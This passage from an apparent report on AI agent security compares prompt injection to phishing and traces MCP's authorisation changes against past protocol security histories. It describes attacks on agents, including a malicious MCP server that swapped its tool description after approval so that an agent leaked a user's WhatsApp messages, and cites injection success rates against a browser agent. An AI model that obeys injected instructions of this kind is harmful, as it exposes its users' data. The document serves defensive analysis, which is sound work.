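Some commentators think phishing is a better analogy than spam. A phishing email persuades its reader to reveal a password or make a payment, and doesn't need to exploit any code. In January 2024, Kellogg's *Application Phishing* proposed replacing the term "prompt injection" with "application phishing". It built on a post by Nathan Hamiel that described prompt injection as social engineering of applications. Kellogg thought the older term encouraged the comparison with SQL injection that the NCSC later criticised.

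Kellogg recommended treating a language model like an employee who might fall for a phishing email. Its operator should give it as little access as possible, run its actions in a virtual machine and restrict who can use it. Kellogg was sceptical of filtering the input, because a model is useful precisely when people can give it almost any text. An application whose input is predictable enough to filter well could probably use something cheaper than a language model.

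Anthropic made the same comparison in August 2025, when it released a test version of Claude that could operate the Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, quotes the company as saying that browser agents face prompt injection just as people face phishing in their inboxes. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison called the 11.2% rate catastrophic. Anthropic reported the 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 nine months later, from different tests.

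The attacks on Moltbook partly fit the comparison. *Agents in the Wild* classified 31.9% of them as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. The boundary between the two is blurred, since a language model can follow a persuasive request as readily as a disguised command. The figures describe how attackers wrote, not which method worked better.

Companies have defended against phishing since the 1990s, and their experience suggests that teaching email users to be careful has limited effect. In an eight-month experiment with over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego's health system, published in 2025, trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff.

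Limiting what a deceived person can give away has worked much better. Early in 2017 Google started requiring its employees to log in with security keys, small devices that check the website's address before they respond. Even if an employee believes a fake login page, the key will not work there. In 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the change.

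Retraining does help models, and developers can update every copy at once, so the lesson about training applies poorly to agents. The lesson about security keys applies well because it resembles the limits that Kellogg and the NCSC recommend. With such limits, the user's safety depends less on whether the model recognises the deception.

Security keys have not ended email fraud, however. Criminals also send invoices with changed bank details, and an employee who pays one is using a real account for something they are authorised to do. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from this fraud, known as business email compromise, in 2024. It counts other phishing separately, and AutoSPF, which sells email authentication, cites FBI figures showing that those losses rose from $70 million to $215.8 million in a year.

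If agents follow this pattern, attackers will shift from stealing access to asking the agent to do things it is allowed to do. They will also have some advantages over people who send phishing emails, because they can practise in private on a copy of the agent's model and reuse a successful method against every assistant that relies on that model. Kellogg adds that a model doesn't become suspicious after repeated attempts, whereas an IT support employee would probably report a caller who kept inventing new reasons to change the chief executive's password. Software around the model can count such attempts, but only if the operator has set it up to.

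The usual defence against a false invoice is to confirm the new bank details through a channel the sender doesn't control, such as a known phone number. Agents can use a similar check for some requests. If an event's description contains an instruction to announce that Thursday's meeting is off, ordinary software can check in the calendar whether the organiser has cancelled the event before the assistant sends any message.

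## 2026: how long the earlier repairs took, and whether agent protocols are faster

Commentators who compare agent protocols with ActiveX, npm or email usually assume that engineers connect a technology first and secure it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said much the same in May 2026, when its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compared MCP to early web protocols. Those protocols also had a "flexible and underspecified design" that gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to build safely.

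The NSA devotes one sentence to the comparison and doesn't predict how long the repairs will take. The earlier technologies give some idea, though the answer depends heavily on which dates one uses.

### What the NSA found

Most of the criticism concerns what MCP leaves to developers. A server doesn't have to check who is calling, and many developers leave authentication out. Those who include it often don't distinguish a caller who may read records from one who may delete them. The core specification also has no rule on when a token must expire, so a stolen one may keep working.

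According to the NSA, a server that a user has approved can often gain new abilities or reach new data without further approval. In one of its examples, researchers at Invariant Labs connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and a separate malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then leaked the user's messages.

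Many implementations also keep no log, or record only basic operational details. The NSA recommends recording every tool call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved. Eight months earlier, Jason Keirstead of the security company Simbian had warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a company with 100,000 employees using agents would be unable to trace who was responsible for what.

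### Dates and intervals for the five precedents

In the table, "first serious abuse" means an attack with real victims, and "first standard remedy" means the first general protection after it. A remedy counts as the default once people get it without asking, or once a law or a large company requires it.

| Precedent | Release | First serious abuse | First standard remedy | Remedy by default | Abuse to remedy | Abuse to default |
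|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things | No single date | Mirai, 2016 | California's password law, passed in 2018 | The same law in force, 2020 | 2 years | 4 years |
| ActiveX | 1996 | Kak worm, 1999 | Chrome's sandboxed extensions, 2010 | Edge without ActiveX, 2015 | 11 years | 16 years |
| npm | 2010 | event-stream, 2018 | Provenance, 2023 | Not yet | 5 years | 8 years so far |
| OAuth apps | 2012 (OAuth 2.0) | Google Docs worm, May 2017 | Google's controls for administrators, July 2017 | Microsoft's approval rule for files, 2025 | 2 months | 8 years |
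| Email | 1982 | Spam through open relays, about 1995 | SPF, 2006 | Google's and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders, 2024 | 11 years | 29 years |

The median time from abuse to remedy is five years. The median time from abuse until the remedy becomes the default is at least eight years, and could grow because npm still doesn't require provenance. The delays are longer when counted from release, at 13 years for OAuth apps, 19 for ActiveX and 42 for email.

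Other reasonable dates give very different results. Sendmail stopped relaying for strangers by default in 1998, so for that part of the email problem the wait was about three years instead of 29. ActiveX stayed enabled in Office until April 2025, which makes its interval 26 years instead of 16. For the Internet of Things, counting to the European Union's rules moves the end date to December 2027, eleven years after Mirai. npm has created lock files by default since May 2017, a year before event-stream, so by that measure the remedy came before the abuse.

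The remedies don't always match the abuses either. Provenance would not have stopped the attack on event-stream, because the maintainer had willingly handed the package over. The hijacking of ua-parser-js is a better match, and it came only two years before provenance. The short intervals generally measure how soon somebody closed one particular hole, while the long ones measure how long the last people took to adopt a general protection. Both critics and defenders of MCP can find a number that suits them in either group.

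Crosley's *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* makes the NSA's comparison more precise. PHP 3, a language for building websites, came out in June 1998 and by default let a visitor's input set variables inside the program. PHP's developers changed this default in April 2002, nearly four years later. Crosley thinks the industry took security seriously only after worms such as Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in July 2001. Crosley predicts that agents will also be hit by a worm before a security culture develops around them.

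Crosley acknowledges that Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server, so the dates don't show that a worm caused the change in PHP. The history of OAuth apps is better evidence. The first controls took two months and a default took eight years, which suggests that a public scare can speed up the first fix without much effect on adoption.

### Five versions of MCP in 20 months

MCP's maintainers have changed its authorisation rules in every revision since the first release:

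| Version | Time since the previous one | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release | No authorisation rules |
| 26 March 2025 | 4 months | A framework based on OAuth |
| 18 June 2025 | Under 3 months | Each token must be for a named server |
| 25 November 2025 | 5 months | Applications can request permissions as they need them |
| 28 July 2026 | 8 months | Applications must check which service answered a sign-in, if it gives its name |
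| 30 March 2027 (planned) | 8 months | Identity for agents is a priority |

Each token names a server to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for others, according to the June 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). If the calendar server in the example obtained a token for the calendar, the mail server would have to refuse it. The November changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also introduced a new way for an application to identify itself, through a web address where it publishes its details. In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated the older method, in which applications registered themselves with each service.

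The other July change addresses an attack on assistants that sign in to several services. A malicious service can trick the assistant into handing over a sign-in code that came from an honest service, and might then exchange the code for a token. Services can now include their own name in the reply, and the application must compare it with the name it expected. But under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), services only "SHOULD" include the name. If a service leaves it out and has never announced that it sends one, the application continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

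Samuel Colvin, a volunteer who helps maintain MCP's Python software, defended the project's pace in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2025. He complained that people treated a company's delay of three weeks or two months as an enormous issue, when MCP was "moving unbelievably fast compared to most protocols". He also conceded that the designers could have been more deliberate about authentication.

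Colvin is right as far as the specification goes. MCP had authorisation rules four months after its release, while email did not get SPF for 24 years. The comparison slightly favours MCP, because its maintainers could adopt OAuth, which other people had spent years developing. The rules also came six months before the postmark-mcp attack, though requiring a login would not have stopped it.

The software lags by much more than two months. In May 2026, 14 months after the first authorisation rules, Zhou and colleagues published a scan in which about 41% of the remote servers they found were still open to anyone. Applications have fallen behind too. On 29 June 2026, a vulnerability database published a flaw in how Cherry Studio, a desktop application for agents, handled the last step of an OAuth sign-in. Crosley points out that MCP's security guidance had covered this kind of mistake a year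 earlier.

New authorisation code can also introduce flaws. In July 2025, researchers at the security company JFrog disclosed one in mcp-remote, a program that connects desktop applications to remote servers. A malicious server could use a specially written sign-in address to run commands on the user's computer. The flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

Revisions have become less frequent, partly on purpose. The maintainers added message batching, which combines several messages into one, in March 2025 and removed it that June without a deprecation period, according to a later proposal from the Model Context Protocol project. Since July 2026, developers have had at least twelve months' notice before the maintainers remove a feature. This helps developers, but it also means that an older, less secure method can remain in the protocol for a year or more after a better one arrives.

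The new six-month release schedule adds further delay. Under the rules that Delimarsky and Soria Parra describe, proposals must be final two and a half months before a release. A security improvement that misses the mid-January 2027 deadline must wait until September, unless the core maintainers vote to admit it as a critical fix.

### What remains optional in December 2026

The July revision, published after the NSA wrote, dealt with some of the agency's concerns. It removed sessions from the protocol, so an attacker can no longer hijack one by stealing its identifier. Requests to remote servers must also include the tool's name in a header, which makes it easier for a company's gateway to record or block calls. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog contains no requirement to keep a log or to ask the user again when a tool description changes.

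Authorisation is still optional. Servers that run on the user's machine are supposed to take their credentials, often a fixed key, from the computer's settings instead of following the OAuth rules. In a roadmap updated on 16 November, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. It also notes that the rules are written for a person who is present with a browser to give consent, while the caller is increasingly an agent working for somebody who isn't there.

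A working group on agent identity was still forming in November. One of its first jobs is to finish a method, called DPoP, that ties a token to a secret key held by the application, so that a thief who copied only the token could not use it. DPoP might have limited the theft from Drift if the attacker had not also found the keys.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol know about the missing logs. *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that the project's roadmap listed audit trails among the things companies lacked, and that the maintainers decided to provide them through extensions instead of the core protocol. Developers can ignore an extension. The project also has a security group whose topics include tamper-evident records and servers that change after approval. The group vets proposals and passes them to other groups, so it can't add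 a requirement by itself.

Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells login software, doubts that leaving so much to developers will work. He accepts that the maintainers made a deliberate choice about a difficult problem, but says developers have usually skipped such work until a breach frightened them (Mello, *MCP security tracks API's playbook*). Mello's article compares MCP to application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another, and says they became secure only after a decade of breaches.

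MCP's official registry has developed slowly. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched a preview on 8 September 2025 that let users report malicious servers and maintainers remove them. To list a server, a publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. This rule would have prevented the developer of postmark-mcp from listing it under Postmark's domain, but not under a personal GitHub account.

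The registry does not scan the servers' code. The Model Context Protocol project says it leaves that to npm, PyPI and the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. *Model Context Protocol Registry*, a set of notes on dsebastien.net, reports that the maintainers froze an early version of the registry's programming interface in October 2025 to prepare for a full release. In late November 2026 the project's registry group still had as a goal a stable first version, which its work plan listed as "Ideating", with no date.

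### USB-C and the early web as hopeful comparisons

MCP's own documentation uses a more encouraging precedent, advising readers to think of the protocol as "a USB-C port for AI applications" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). USB-C replaced many different cables with one standard plug, and the comparison has predicted MCP's adoption well.

USB's security record is less reassuring. In 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell demonstrated BadUSB, an attack in which a reprogrammed memory stick identifies itself to the computer as a keyboard and then types commands. The computer accepts the device's description of itself, much as an assistant accepts a tool description from a server. The companies behind USB announced an authentication standard for USB-C in 2016, but manufacturers don't have to use it.

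Dash (2025), in *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, makes a stronger case for optimism. Dash, who worked on blogging software in the 2000s, calls the MCP specification little more than a vague set of ideas, but thinks it matters more that everyone adopted it. HTML, the language of web pages, was also a poor specification, and people built the web on it. Dash thinks the protocols that win are the slightly vague ones that everyone adopts quickly.

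In the same essay, Dash calls the security risks "enormously high" and expects nobody to fix them until some terrible violations attract bad press. So the optimist and the critics expect the same order of events, and disagree mainly about whether the result is worth it.

Dash also invokes Jon Postel, who specified SMTP and is associated with the rule that software should be strict about what it sends and tolerant of what it receives. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, agree that publishing early, with flaws, probably helped the internet succeed. But they warn that tolerance lets mistakes become permanent. For example, some servers used to drop an encrypted connection if the opening message ended in a certain harmless way. So many of these servers were in use that everyone else's software had to avoid ending the message that way.

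Their remedy is to keep revising both the specification and the software built on it. MCP's maintainers have revised the specification well, but revising the software gets harder as the protocol grows. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads of its software kits had quadrupled that year.

### Precedents that went better

Critics of MCP tend to choose precedents that went badly, which makes "connect first, secure later" look like a law. A less obvious bias is that people remember the protocols that became popular, and security has little to do with popularity. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board, drew on case studies and found that a protocol's initial success depended mostly on meeting a real need and being useful before everyone else had adopted it. Good technical design made little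 difference. Privacy-Enhanced Mail, a 1993 standard for signing and encrypting email, had the security that ordinary email lacked, but hardly anyone used it, and nobody cites it as a precedent for MCP.

Popular protocols therefore often start out insecure. Thaler and Aboba found that such protocols can still thrive if their designers can extend them to fix the flaws. One of their examples is WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi. Researchers broke it in 2001, an improved replacement arrived in 2003, and from 2006 every newly certified Wi-Fi device had to support a stronger one. Those five years are shorter than most of the intervals in the table. Even so, thieves got in through a shop's old WEP network and stole at least 45 million card numbers from the retailer TJX, in a breach disclosed in 2007.

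They also advise waiting five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure, but by failure they mean that nobody uses it, so this advice doesn't excuse MCP's security problems. MCP is closer to what they call wild success, when people use a protocol far beyond its original purpose. They warn that this attracts attackers and makes old design decisions unsuitable. A missing login mattered much less in MCP's original setting, a desktop application.

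Three other technologies are often considered successes.

**Browser JavaScript.** Netscape added JavaScript to its browser in 1995. Scripts could not open the user's files, and within months Netscape also stopped them from reading pages from other sites. Browser makers kept repairing the holes that researchers found in these limits. Browsers have run strangers' programs ever since, mostly without the disasters of ActiveX.

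JavaScript did much worse with strangers' text. If a website displays a visitor's comment without cleaning it, the comment can contain a script, and the browser will run it as though the site had written it. In October 2005, one such script copied itself to more than a million MySpace profiles within a day. Browsers have offered sites a way to restrict these scripts since the early 2010s, but the weakness, called cross-site scripting, still topped the 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, a US research organisation. JavaScript's success therefore applies to something like the calendar program on the laptop, but the stranger's invitation is more like the problem that remains.

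**Phone app stores.** When Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, apps already ran in a sandbox and Apple's staff reviewed each one. Google's store for Android opened that October with a sandbox but no advance review. In March 2011, Google found more than 50 malicious apps in its store and deleted them both from the store and, remotely, from people's phones. The drawback of such control was that Apple took up to 30% of sales and could reject apps that competed with its own. MCP's registry has no such control over servers, which anyone can install without it.

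**HTTPS** encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but most sites left it off because certificates cost money and took effort to install. In October 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on a shared Wi-Fi network take over other people's Facebook accounts. Let's Encrypt began offering free, automated certificates to the public in December 2015, and in July 2018 Chrome began marking every page without HTTPS as "Not secure". Chrome's change came nearly eight years after Firesheep and more than twenty after Netscape introduced HTTPS, about as long as it took to repair the technologies critics cite. HTTPS counts as a success because nearly all web traffic now uses it.

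JavaScript and the app stores had limits from the start, before millions of programs depended on unlimited access. The web didn't require HTTPS from the start, but supporters of HTTPS made it cheap, and browser makers then had enough influence to penalize sites that didn't use it. In all three cases, a company that controlled how people reached the software was willing to restrict it. Control alone isn't enough, since Microsoft had it over ActiveX but for years kept the technology working for companies whose internal software depended on it.

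MCP's maintainers write the rules but can't block a server that breaks them, whereas the makers of assistants can. GitHub Copilot, for example, lets a company restrict its developers to servers in an approved registry. Thomson and Schinazi observe that mistakes spread when existing software tolerates them, but that new software has to be correct to work at all if existing software rejects mistakes. If the most popular assistants refused to complete a sign-in with any service that left its name out of the reply, most services would probably add it quickly, without waiting for the next revision of MCP.

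No company could force this alone. In *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*, Woods (2026) reports that David Clark, who helped design the internet, doubts that one company will win the AI market, because one person can use Claude while another uses Gemini. If one assistant rejects a developer's server, the developer could then send users to a less strict assistant. But Firefox and Chrome were also competitors, and both started warning about unencrypted login pages in January 2017.
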